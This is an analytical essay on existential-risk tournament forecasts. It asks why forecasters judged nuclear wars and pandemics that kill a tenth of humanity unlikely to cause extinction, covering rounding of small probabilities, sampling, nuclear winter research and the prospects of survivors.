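A forecast for 2100 also covers the years up to 2050, so subtracting the 2050 forecast gives a rough estimate for 2051 to 2100. On this calculation, the superforecasters expected 0.2 percent of nuclear catastrophes up to 2030 to end in extinction, compared with 0.7 percent of those from 2031 to 2050 and 2.9 percent of those from 2051 to 2100. For AI, the figures are 1, 4 and 25 percent. Slow deaths after a war late in a forecast period account for only part of the change.

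The forecasters may have expected disasters to become deadlier over time, which makes sense for AI. A system available in 2028 might help someone start a disaster but would probably lack the means to find and kill the survivors, while a system in 2090 might have them. The AI experts' ratio fits this explanation, because it has almost reached its final value by 2050, when the superforecasters' ratio is still 24. The experts also expected advanced AI sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that experts gave a 9 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while superforecasters gave 1 percent.

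Expected changes in technology are a weaker explanation for nuclear weapons, since the superforecasters thought the world's stock of warheads would hardly grow, though they may have been thinking of new kinds of weapon or of wars that also involve engineered diseases. Rounding probably explains some of the fall. The superforecasters' medians for nuclear extinction are 0.001 percent for 2030 and 0.01 percent for 2050, and their median for AI extinction by 2030 is 0.0001 percent. These are all powers of ten, so many forecasters probably chose only an order of magnitude. A forecaster who would round anything between 0.0003 and 0.003 percent to 0.001 percent could have an unrounded nuclear ratio for 2030 anywhere from about 170 to 1,700.

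Superforecasters were more consistent when they forecast extinction from natural causes. Their medians for the three dates were 0.0004, 0.0014 and 0.0043 percent, each of which works out to about 0.00005 percent a year. They were consistent even with numbers as small as the nuclear ones, presumably because they could multiply published rates for asteroid impacts and eruptions by the number of years. No such rate exists for extinction by nuclear war.

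The fall in the AI ratio seems to reflect mostly what forecasters really expected, while the fall in the nuclear ratio seems to do so only partly. The nuclear ratio for 2030 deserves little weight. The ratio for 2100 is more reliable because its extinction median is the largest of the three and shows no sign of such coarse rounding.

### Putting a number on a tiny probability

The best evidence that the wording of a question can change an extinction forecast comes from the institute's survey of the public. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that his team recruited several hundred people online and asked them about the same risks. Their median forecast was 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. Both figures are between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger at first thought the institute could have just surveyed the public instead.

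The institute then surveyed the same people again, first showing them the known probabilities of about ten events, such as a coin landing tails or dying from a lightning strike (about 1 in 300,000). Respondents now had to answer in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

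The new answers aren't obviously better than the old ones. When the institute removed the least likely events from the list in a further survey, several respondents chose the lowest number left. Karger thinks such people may be bad at judging small probabilities, or may just want to say that the risk is very low. The experiment also changed two things at once, by showing people examples and having them answer in odds instead of percentages. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement suggested separating the two effects by giving one group very unlikely examples in percentages and another group fairly likely examples in odds.

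An effect like this can distort extinction forecasts much more than catastrophe forecasts. Suppose someone thinks catastrophe has a 5 percent chance and extinction a one in a million chance, a ratio of 50,000. If a form asks for percentages, she may enter 5 and 1 to avoid writing a long decimal, which makes her ratio 5, the same as the public's ratio for nuclear weapons. If she then sees a list of rare events and picks the smallest number on it, 1 in 30 million, for extinction, her ratio becomes 1.5 million. Her catastrophe forecast stays at 5 percent both times because people use that number in ordinary life.

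Real respondents also gave much lower chances of catastrophe after seeing the examples, so some of the change would cancel out in a ratio. But the public's ratios are still very weak evidence of how many people would survive a nuclear war.

It is less clear how much this matters for the tournament. Superforecasters gave medians as low as 0.0001 percent, so they could go well below 1 percent. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on tournament participants than on the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that the published estimates could still be badly wrong even if the employee was right, for example if the new format cut the superforecasters' figures by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000.

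The wording of a question can affect experts' forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some AI researchers for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others for the probability that it would happen by a given year. A person with consistent beliefs should give matching answers to both, but the researchers' answers differed on every prediction question, and the survey averaged the two. Those questions were about dates, so they can't show how much the wording would change a forecast of extinction. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the reference probabilities on superforecasters or experts.

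### Which way the error probably goes

Avital Morris, writing with the institute about its research plans, describes two opposite mistakes. People usually treat the probability of very unlikely events as zero, but when asked to think carefully about such an event, they tend to give it too much weight. The first mistake makes the gap look too large, because the extinction forecast falls towards zero while the catastrophe forecast stays the same, and the second makes the gap look too small.

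A simple model shows how large the second mistake could be. Suppose people report a probability *p* as *k* × *p*^*γ*, where *k* and *γ* are constants. The constant *k* cancels when one probability is divided by another, so a true ratio *R* is reported as *R*^*γ*. People report ratios correctly if *γ* is 1, understate them if it is below 1, and exaggerate them if it is above 1. If forecasters report a hundredfold difference as a tenfold one, *γ* is 0.5. The superforecasters' nuclear ratio of 54 would then correspond to a true ratio of about 2,900, and their AI ratio of 5.6 to about 31. If *γ* is 1.25, the true ratios would be about 24 and 4.

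In each of these cases the nuclear ratio remains well above the AI ratio. The same people answered both sets of questions, for the same date and in the same format, so a general weakness at estimating small probabilities can't easily explain why their two ratios differ by a factor of ten. That weakness could still put both ratios far from the truth.

Tournament participants spent four months thinking about extinction, so on Morris's account they should have been more likely to overstate its probability than to ignore it. But their forecasts fell. According to Karger, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction from AI went from 6 percent at the first stage to 3 percent at the end, and the superforecasters' went from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. He doesn't put much weight on the change, since other events at the time could have affected people's views.

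Comparison values can also push a forecast up. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely a given person in the United States was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably killed more people and changed her answer to one in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at about one in 50,000. This single example illustrates the method's purpose, which is to give people a scale to reason with, but it doesn't prove that the method works.

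Experiments can test whether it works in general, because events such as lightning deaths have known rates. Karger described a large experiment, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov, that asks for low probabilities in different ways and checks which way gives the most accurate answers. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that the choice of method made a difference, though Karger didn't know whether that would hold up. Morris proposes testing whether top forecasters contradict themselves when judging tiny probabilities, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true odds. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute still listed better methods for low-probability forecasts among its forthcoming work.

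Unlike lightning deaths, though, which happen every year, human extinction has never happened. Learning to distinguish one in 10,000 from one in a million on familiar causes of death would make someone better at expressing a belief about nuclear war, but might not give them better grounds for holding it.

### Little reward for precision

Participants also had little to gain from estimating tiny probabilities accurately. Before the tournament, Karger and colleagues listed this among ten problems that any contest on existential risk would have to solve. They recommended a scoring rule that makes fine distinctions between small probabilities worth the effort, an answer format that can express those distinctions, and practice on probabilities below 1 percent.

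The Brier score, a common way of scoring forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is *p* and a forecaster reports *q*, the mistake adds (*q* − *p*)² to the expected score. Suppose the superforecasters' nuclear figures are exactly right. Reporting a tenth of the catastrophe figure, 0.4 percent instead of 4 percent, adds about 0.0013 on average. The same tenfold mistake on extinction adds about 0.0000004. The penalty is about 2,900 times smaller, the square of the ratio between the two probabilities.

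For 2050 and 2100, the tournament rewarded participants only for predicting other people's forecasts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the institute's report mainly uses participants' own forecasts, which earned no reward. Hadshar counts the incentives as an advantage of the tournament over ordinary expert surveys. This is a fair point about the effort put into the tournament as a whole, but it applies only indirectly to the widely quoted medians.

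On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considered whether forecasters might give low estimates of extinction risk because nobody can collect a prize after humanity has died out. This would widen the gap, since most people would survive a catastrophe and could still be paid. He thought this incentive mattered little, because most of the money was for other things, such as persuading teammates and forecasting smaller events. He also doubted that anyone would put much effort into choosing between 0.4 percent and 3 percent. Such carelessness would add noise to the extinction figures without clearly pushing them up or down.

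### Who took part

About 500 people applied to join the tournament as experts, and analysts sorted them by their publications and work history. Karger calls the resulting group a "convenience sample" because it consists of people who were willing to spend four months making forecasts. Many of them were also already interested in existential risk.

This kind of recruitment probably makes the experts' ratios too small. On nuclear war, the existential-risk researchers differed from the experts in other fields almost entirely in their extinction forecasts, so adding more of them would raise the extinction figure and barely change the catastrophe figure. Karger points out that the people who worry most may have been too busy working on the risks to join, which would bias the sample the other way. He isn't very concerned, because the experts' estimates are similar to earlier ones, but the agreement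 is less reassuring because some of those earlier estimates also came from people with a special interest in extinction, such as participants in the 2008 Oxford conference.

Superforecasters also chose whether to take part. Three told Karger that they didn't want to join because they thought the risks were small and the experts were wrong. Adding three sceptics would barely change a median of nearly 90 answers, but others may have stayed away without saying why. Such sceptics would presumably give very low extinction forecasts, so the superforecasters' ratio might have been higher if they had all taken part.

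The experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51 percent compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, according to a comment on the institute's announcement. The commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, which made them more willing to accept arguments that extinction is a serious risk, and suggested giving all the participants a personality test. This explanation is a reasonable guess, but there is no evidence for it yet.

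The quality of the experts is uncertain too. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. But participants worked in separate teams, so he saw only a small part of the tournament. Alexander, who quotes McCluskey, thinks many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before.

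Even a random sample of 13 nuclear experts or seven biorisk experts would give only a rough estimate of the median view in the larger population they came from. Each person sampled has an even chance of being above or below that median. With seven people, the only range of answers that covers it at least 95 percent of the time runs from the lowest answer to the highest. With 13 people the range runs from the third lowest to the third highest, and with 88 from about the 35th to the 54th. The seven biorisk experts' ratio for engineered pathogens was 3, but the ratio for the larger population could be almost anywhere within the range of their answers.

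The medians of larger groups can also shift when a few people are left out. Seventy-eight of the 88 superforecasters answered a later survey, and Hadshar gives their tournament median for extinction from AI by 2100 as 0.225 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for the full group. If the smaller group's catastrophe median was still about 2.13 percent, its ratio of catastrophe to extinction would be 9.5 instead of 5.6, and leaving out ten people would have closed a fair part of the distance between the ratios for AI and nuclear weapons.

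### What the resolved questions show

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on them. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

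Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the result that occurred. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
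| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The errors therefore don't come from a general habit of expecting too much or too little change.

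If AI is advancing faster than the superforecasters expected, dangerous systems may arrive sooner than they assumed, and their AI ratio of 24 for 2050 is probably too high. The AI experts' 4.5 looks like the better guess for that date. The superforecasters may not agree. Alexander reports that when the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most had not changed their minds.

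Two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, beat the individual forecasters. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur, or quantities that move slowly. This doesn't mean that the forecasters gave unlikely events too much weight. Someone who correctly gives each of ten independent events a 2 percent chance will still score worse than someone who says zero every time if none of them happens, which is 82 percent likely.

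The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to believe. But it found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The accuracy results therefore give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' nuclear ratio of 54 to the nuclear experts' 15. The 38 questions used to measure accuracy also didn't cover what happens to the survivors after a tenth of humanity has died.

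More questions will resolve in 2030, including one on nuclear weapons causing significant casualties. The results may improve estimates of how likely a nuclear war is, but the extinction forecasts will remain almost untestable. The nuclear experts gave extinction by 2100 a 0.55 percent chance, and the superforecasters gave it 0.074 percent. If people are still alive in 2100, someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right should favour the superforecasters by odds of only about 1.005 to 1.

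## Why a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity might leave survivors

Nobody will be able to score the nuclear extinction forecasts, so the reasons behind them matter more than usual. Much of what the tournament's teams wrote concerned the likelihood of war. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most common base rate for a nuclear catastrophe was zero, because the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Other forecasters counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years, and some dismissed the Second World War as an outlier and went back to zero. Some then applied the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that sets the highest plausible rate of an event that has never happened at three divided by the number of trials. For 77 years without a catastrophe, this gives about 3.9 percent a year, or a chance of up to 95 percent by 2100, which rules out almost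 nothing. Others listed near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis and guessed how close each had come to war. One team noted that the choice of base rate can change the answer tenfold or more.

The catastrophe-to-extinction ratio escapes most of this trouble, because a higher chance of equally deadly wars raises both probabilities by the same factor. It depends on what happens to people once the war has started. The teams' documents and research on social collapse supply five premises for a large ratio:

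1. The targets would lie mostly in the Northern Hemisphere.
2. Blast and fallout would not reach everyone.
3. Nuclear winter would cut food supplies much more in some places than in others.
4. Some refuge populations, meaning groups that survive because they are isolated, well supplied or overlooked, could feed themselves.
5. A few thousand survivors could rebuild the population.

### Targets, blast and fallout

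All nine countries with nuclear weapons lie in the Northern Hemisphere, and so do most of their likely targets. Forecasters pointed out that a war between great powers would mainly hit the north, and that nobody would aim at the Arctic tundra or an isolated Pacific island. Scott Alexander argued in *The Extinction Tournament* that people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive the blasts and probably any nuclear winter that followed. Australia might still be hit by a few warheads because it is an ally of the United States, but they would leave most of the continent intact.

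The blasts would also kill a smaller share of humanity than many people expect. A 2022 study led from Rutgers University modeled six nuclear wars. In the largest, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each hit cities in the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom and kill about 360 million people directly. That is about 5 percent of the 6.7 billion people in the countries studied, so even this war would not kill the tenth of humanity that the tournament counts as a catastrophe until people began to starve. Some forecasters similarly ruled out nuclear terrorism as a cause of catastrophe because no terrorist group could plausibly acquire hundreds of weapons.

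Luisa Rodriguez estimated the reach of fallout in an essay on whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction. She started from a 1983 study of a 10,000-megaton war, in which fallout lethal to any adult covered about 30 percent of the land in the Northern Hemisphere. The American and Russian arsenals now hold about 2,500 megatons, so the lethal area would be about 7.5 percent of that land if it shrank in proportion. This could still include the homes of billions of people, because 95 percent of the world's population lives on a tenth of its land.

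Nuclear power stations could add to the contamination. Rodriguez counts around 440 civilian reactors, some of which might melt down if their backup generators failed. But Australia has only one reactor, and the Chernobyl accident contaminated less than 60,000 square miles, about 2 percent of Australia's area. Only a small part of that had lethal levels. Her scaling is crude, and she spent only two to three hours on radiation. There is a wide margin for error, though, because even four times today's megatonnage would leave about 70 percent of the north's land free of lethal fallout.

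### Nuclear winter

In the early 1980s, scientists gave the name "nuclear winter" to the cooling that could follow a large nuclear war. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and where enough fuel burns at once, the fires can merge into a firestorm, with a strong rising column of hot air that carries soot upwards. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years because sunlight heats it and lifts it further. This soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight, so the land below cools, rainfall drops and crops fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

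The Rutgers-led team put six amounts of soot into a climate model, used the results to simulate crops and fisheries, and worked out how many people each country could feed. They assumed that countries would stop trading food and that people would eat all stored food in the first year. The table shows their results when half the grain now fed to animals goes to people. Those who eat get 1,911 kilocalories a day, and everyone else gets nothing. The first five rows cover wars between India and Pakistan, and the last covers the seven-country war described above.

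| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | People killed directly | People without food at the end of year 2 | Share of population without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.43 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.08 billion | 31% |
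| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.51 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.34 billion | 80% |

These figures are the source of the widely quoted claims that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

No war in the table kills a tenth of humanity without famine, and the direct toll of the largest one would have to nearly double to do so. If these numbers are right, almost any nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would involve famine. The death toll reaches a tenth somewhere between 5 and 16 million tonnes of soot, which a war between two regional powers could produce. But even in the worst case in the table, about 1.36 billion people still have food at the end of the second year, some 270,000 times the tournament's threshold for extinction.

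That count of survivors could be too high. In the largest war, crop production is lowest in the third and fourth years, at about a tenth of normal. The team's calculation leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and extra ultraviolet light, but it also leaves out some things that would help, including cold-tolerant crops, greenhouses and foods that need little light.

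The famine would be uneven. In the largest simulated war, food calories fall by 99 percent in the United States, Russia and China in the second year, but by 65 percent in India. Australia does best, because wheat provides nearly half its calories once trade stops, and the simulated wheat there yields more than usual or only slightly less. New Zealand also suffers less than most. The scientists expected refugees from Asia and elsewhere to head for both countries, so the people living there now might have to share the surplus. That could leave Australia crowded and hungry, but it would still be far from killing everyone there.

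### The dispute over soot

All of these results depend on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere, and scientists disagree about that. Andrew Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, an article for the Arms Control Association, writes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at American nuclear weapons laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, mostly don't. The two sides largely agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but the skeptics doubt that city fires would send that much so high.

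Ross thinks that the weapons laboratories have an interest in playing down nuclear winter, because a country that would starve after its own successful first strike has less reason to keep the ability to launch one. He accepts that their criticisms are not always wrong. One tournament team suspected the opposite bias, noting that most researchers who study nuclear winter seem to have campaigned for arms control, though it couldn't tell whether the campaigning or the frightening results came first. Both suspicions may be fair, but they don't help much in estimating how high the smoke would rise.

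Congress ordered the National Academies to review the evidence, which led to *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee found large uncertainties at every step. Modern cities contain different materials from the cities that burned in the past, so those earlier fires may be poor guides. Nobody knows well how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, how often separate fires would merge, or how much soot would be washed out by rain as it rose. The committee also thought that countries would probably use about half of their arsenals, and its largest baseline scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in the largest famine estimate. It wanted future scenarios to include a realistic mix of targets inside and outside cities, which would presumably mean less soot per warhead.

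These points favour the critics a little, but they don't show that nuclear winter wouldn't happen. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not say what outcome a war of a given size would have. Fallout was outside the study's scope. The National Academies carried out the study under a contract with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that runs the weapons laboratories. A United Nations panel plans to publish its own study in 2027, the UN's first since 1988.

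Teams in the tournament, which took place before this review, had the same argument. Some forecasters believed that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Teams also asked whether soot from volcanoes was a good stand-in for soot from burning cities, and noted that the season of the war would affect the result. One team wrote that the severity of a nuclear winter was "both very unclear and very important to answering the question at hand".

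The institute names this disagreement as a major reason why the extinction forecasts differed. But doubts about nuclear winter should also lower the forecast of catastrophe, since it is hard for a war to kill 800 million people without causing famine. Expecting mild winters could even raise the ratio of the catastrophe forecast to the extinction forecast, because a war that produces 16 million tonnes of soot adds to the probability of catastrophe but almost nothing to the probability of extinction. Only expecting very severe winters clearly lowers the ratio.

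### Feeding the survivors

Rodriguez tried to work out what would happen to the survivors after the first famine. She may have spent more time on the question than anyone else, according to *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, an interview published by 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation she later joined. Her essay asks whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. It defines a collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport, communication and government systems for more than six months.

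In the closest of her three cases to a severe nuclear war, 90 percent of people die, roads and power lines are in ruins, and a nuclear winter follows. She judged extinction very unlikely and expected between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people to survive the famine and fighting. In a worse case, a war with both nuclear and biological weapons leaves only 800,000 people alive, and she still judged extinction fairly unlikely. She thought extinction would become more likely than not if the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

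Rodriguez's main reason is what she calls the grace period, when survivors could live on the contents of shops, warehouses and grain stores. With 800 million survivors, she thought it would last between a year and a decade or more, although she warned that her sources were poor and that she had ignored spoilage. People could use the time to learn to fish and farm. She took seriously cases where people failed to learn these skills, such as the Franklin expedition, whose more than 100 explorers died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. But she estimates that 1 to 2 billion people are already subsistence farmers, and modern survivors would also have books, knives and matches.

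The length of the winter is a weaker point in her argument. She assumed the cold would last ten years at most, after which ordinary farming could resume. The National Academies committee thought temperature changes might persist for decades after the smoke cleared, and that growing ice cover could cause long-lasting ice age conditions. Decades of cold would outlast any grace period, though people in the tropics and the far south might still be able to farm.

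Rodriguez also calculated how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. If there are *n* separate groups of survivors, and each independently has a probability *p* of dying out, the chance that they all die out is *p*^*n*. With 800 groups, each with a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 such groups, it is 45 percent. She thought 99 percent was far too pessimistic for a group of 10,000 people. At 90 percent, the chance of extinction with 80 groups falls to about 1 in 5,000.

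Everything here depends on the groups failing independently, as she acknowledges. A nuclear winter affects every group, and survivors everywhere might be too frightened of strangers to cooperate. They might also all end up in one habitable region, such as part of Australia, where one more disaster could kill everyone. Suppose there is a probability *c* of some shock that wipes out all the groups together. The chance of extinction then becomes

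*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*^*n*.

If *c* is 5 percent, the chance of extinction is just over 5 percent whether there are 800 groups or 8 million. The calculation with independent groups is a good answer to someone who thinks farming after a nuclear war would be very hard, but not to someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that all the refuges would fail for the same reason.

### How few people are enough

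The minimum viable population is the smallest number of people with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. Rodriguez estimates it at 100 to 1,000, given a reasonable balance of men and women. Falling below it raises the risk of inherited disease but doesn't make extinction certain. She notes that today's roughly 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several genetic diseases, but their population still grew quickly.

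Even a large number of survivors could be split into groups that are too small. If 800,000 survivors lived in bands of ten spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Rodriguez thought some would manage this within a generation, especially because people would gather at rivers, roads and old cities. Her estimate leaves out mountains and seas, and she assumed that the bands would want to meet. She considered it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all avoid one another for a generation.

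The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived, a threshold 5 to 50 times the minimum viable population. The ability of a few thousand people to rebuild therefore doesn't affect the superforecasters' ratio of 54, but it should make the ratio for literal extinction larger.

### Later disasters, larger arsenals and very low estimates

Rodriguez set aside two longer routes to extinction, a second catastrophe and centuries of economic stagnation. Stagnation hardly affects a forecast for 2100, but a second catastrophe could come quickly. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* agreed that nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction directly, but argued that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect. An all-out war could lead a state to release a hidden arsenal of biological weapons, and could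 wreck everyone's defences against them. It could also leave a dictatorship in control of advanced AI, which would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction.

This is the strongest reply to Rodriguez because a pathogen could strike many refuges at once. Modest assumptions would also close the gap between the superforecasters and the nuclear experts. If one in ten nuclear catastrophes led to the release of biological weapons, and half of those releases ended in extinction, the probability of extinction given a nuclear catastrophe would rise by 5 percentage points, from 1.9 to 6.9 percent. Both assumed rates are invented, however, and when the post's author asked for evidence that war would make a release much more likely, the commenter's next reply offered none. A forecaster might also reasonably have counted such deaths under engineered pathogens instead of nuclear weapons.

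Larger arsenals are a less convincing reply. In the famine estimates, doubling the 100-kiloton warheads used in a war between India and Pakistan from 250 to 500 raises the soot only from 37 to 47 million tonnes. The National Academies committee also notes that the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough. Larger arsenals don't seem to explain the experts' higher forecasts either. The superforecasters expected 13,500 warheads in 2040, while the five existential-risk researchers who answered expected 10,200 and the single nuclear expert expected 11,990. Six people are a tiny sample, but if arsenals were the reason, their answers should have been higher than the superforecasters'.

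Others think even 1.9 percent is far too high. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) found that 10 of the 161 tournament forecasters put the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. The Effective Altruism Forum post puts the chance at about 6 in a trillion per year, compared with about 3.6 in a million implied by the superforecasters' forecast for 2050. Its estimate uses a one in a million chance of extinction if the world can't produce enough food, a figure based on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. A commenter objected that species last that long in ordinary conditions, which is little guide to how they fare in a famine.

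Another commenter objected more generally that a forecast should average over the views that might be right. A person who is 90 percent sure that the risk is nil, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 0.001 percent, should report at least 0.0001 percent. The same reasoning applies to the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction. Someone who is 90 percent confident in Rodriguez's argument, and thinks extinction would follow 19 percent of catastrophes if she is wrong, should answer 1.9 percent. On this view, the superforecasters' figure could come mainly from doubt about the argument, without a detailed account of how the last refuge fails.

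### Which premise separates 7 percent from 1.9 percent

Someone can accept the nuclear experts' figure of about 7 percent without expecting warheads to fall evenly around the world or fallout to cover it. They can also believe that a few thousand people could rebuild the population, because the tournament would already have counted humanity as extinct. But they have to doubt the premises about food, and there are two ways to do so.

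An expert could think that severe winters occur in a larger share of nuclear catastrophes than superforecasters think. Suppose that only a severe winter can cause extinction, and that both groups agree on how often one does so. The experts' estimate of that share would then have to be 3.7 times the superforecasters' estimate. Even if the experts put it at 100 percent, the superforecasters would have to put it at only 27 percent. This is possible, since the teams disagreed widely about nuclear winter, but the experts would have to be confident about fires and soot, where the National Academies committee found mostly uncertainty.

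Or she could agree about the winters but doubt that the refuges would succeed or fail independently. The superforecasters' figure implies about a 98 percent chance that at least 5,000 people survive a nuclear catastrophe, and the experts' figure implies 93 percent. The experts' extra 5 points of risk are hard to justify by hunger alone, since the largest war in the famine estimates leaves over a billion people with food in the second year and Australia's wheat nearly intact. They are easier to justify if she expects a nuclear war to also cause something else that could reach Australia, such as the release of a pathogen.

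## Why a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity might leave survivors

A disease could reach places where people might survive a nuclear war, such as Australia, but it would still be hard for it to kill nearly everyone. Suppose a disease infects 99 percent of the world's 8 billion people and kills 99 percent of those it infects, which no pandemic has come close to doing. About 80 million people never catch it and another 79 million recover, leaving roughly 160 million, or about 32,000 times the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000. To leave fewer than 5,000, the disease would have to infect about 99.99997 percent of people and kill the same percentage of those infected.

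This sum leaves out the deaths that would follow the pandemic. Hospitals, farms and police forces would have lost nearly all their staff, and many survivors would be alone or too young to look after themselves. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of research on what could kill everyone, describes a scenario in which one or more pandemics disrupt food, water, power and policing. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that if disease ever led to extinction, it would most plausibly be in combination with other causes. But to cause extinction, the aftermath would have to kill all but one in 32,000 of the survivors. A pandemic would also leave fields, warehouses and the climate unharmed, and each survivor would have about fifty times as much stored food as before.

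### Why epidemics stop

An epidemic slows down as it runs out of people who can still catch the disease. Suppose each case infects three others at the start. Once two-thirds of the population have caught the disease, two of those three people are already immune or dead, so each case leads to only one new case. After that, new infections fall, and some people never catch it. In the simplest model, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the share of people who escape, *s*, satisfies

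*s* = e^(−*R*(1 − *s*)),

where *R* is the number of people each case infects at the start. If *R* is 3, *s* is about 6 percent, or 480 million people.

A more contagious disease would leave fewer people uninfected. But real populations mix less evenly than the model assumes, which helps more people escape infection, and frightened people change their behaviour. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) cites an estimate that simple public health measures in Wuhan and Hubei may have cut Covid-19 cases by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. A much deadlier disease would presumably make people keep apart sooner, as long as they knew it was there.

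People's immune systems also differ. In *The Ultimate Resource*, the infectious disease physician Amesh Adalja argues that the human immune system can adapt to almost any pathogen, and that genetic variation protects some people from diseases that kill others, such as HIV and malaria. He concludes that almost any outbreak "will leave a substantial proportion of the population alive to rebuild". He also gives a lot of credit to foresight, sanitation and vaccines, but points out that the human population was growing before vaccines and antibiotics existed. His argument therefore doesn't depend on medicine working during the pandemic.

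Natural selection can also work against the deadliest strains, because a pathogen that kills its host quickly often has less chance to spread. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie count this among the good reasons to doubt that disease could end humanity. They add that, to cause extinction, a disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and get past every cure and countermeasure.

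Their paper nevertheless argues that the risk deserves more attention, and gives examples of how deadly disease can be. European diseases, often several at once, reached Native American peoples who had no immunity to them. The Massachusett lost 86 percent of their population, the Quiripi-Unquachog 95 percent and the Western Abenaki 98 percent. These cases are the best evidence that a whole society can have almost no protection against a disease. But if the entire world lost the same share as the Western Abenaki, 160 million people would survive, as many as with the invented disease above.

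Infectious disease contributed to 3.7 percent of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, according to figures that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. Most of the victims that Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention were amphibians, and the only mammal was a species of rat on Christmas Island. That rat is a poor model for humans, who live on every continent, because it lived only on one small island and had no distant populations that might have escaped the disease.

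### What the forecasters wrote about pandemics

The teams' written arguments about pathogens concern events smaller than a catastrophe, such as a pathogen that kills more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. For natural pathogens, most teams started from the historical record. They usually put the rate of such epidemics between 0.1 and 0.5 percent a year, most often at 0.3 to 0.35 percent, though they disagreed about which centuries to count and how far to trust the data. Williams reports that several teams calculated from this rate a 20 to 24 percent chance of such an epidemic by 2100.

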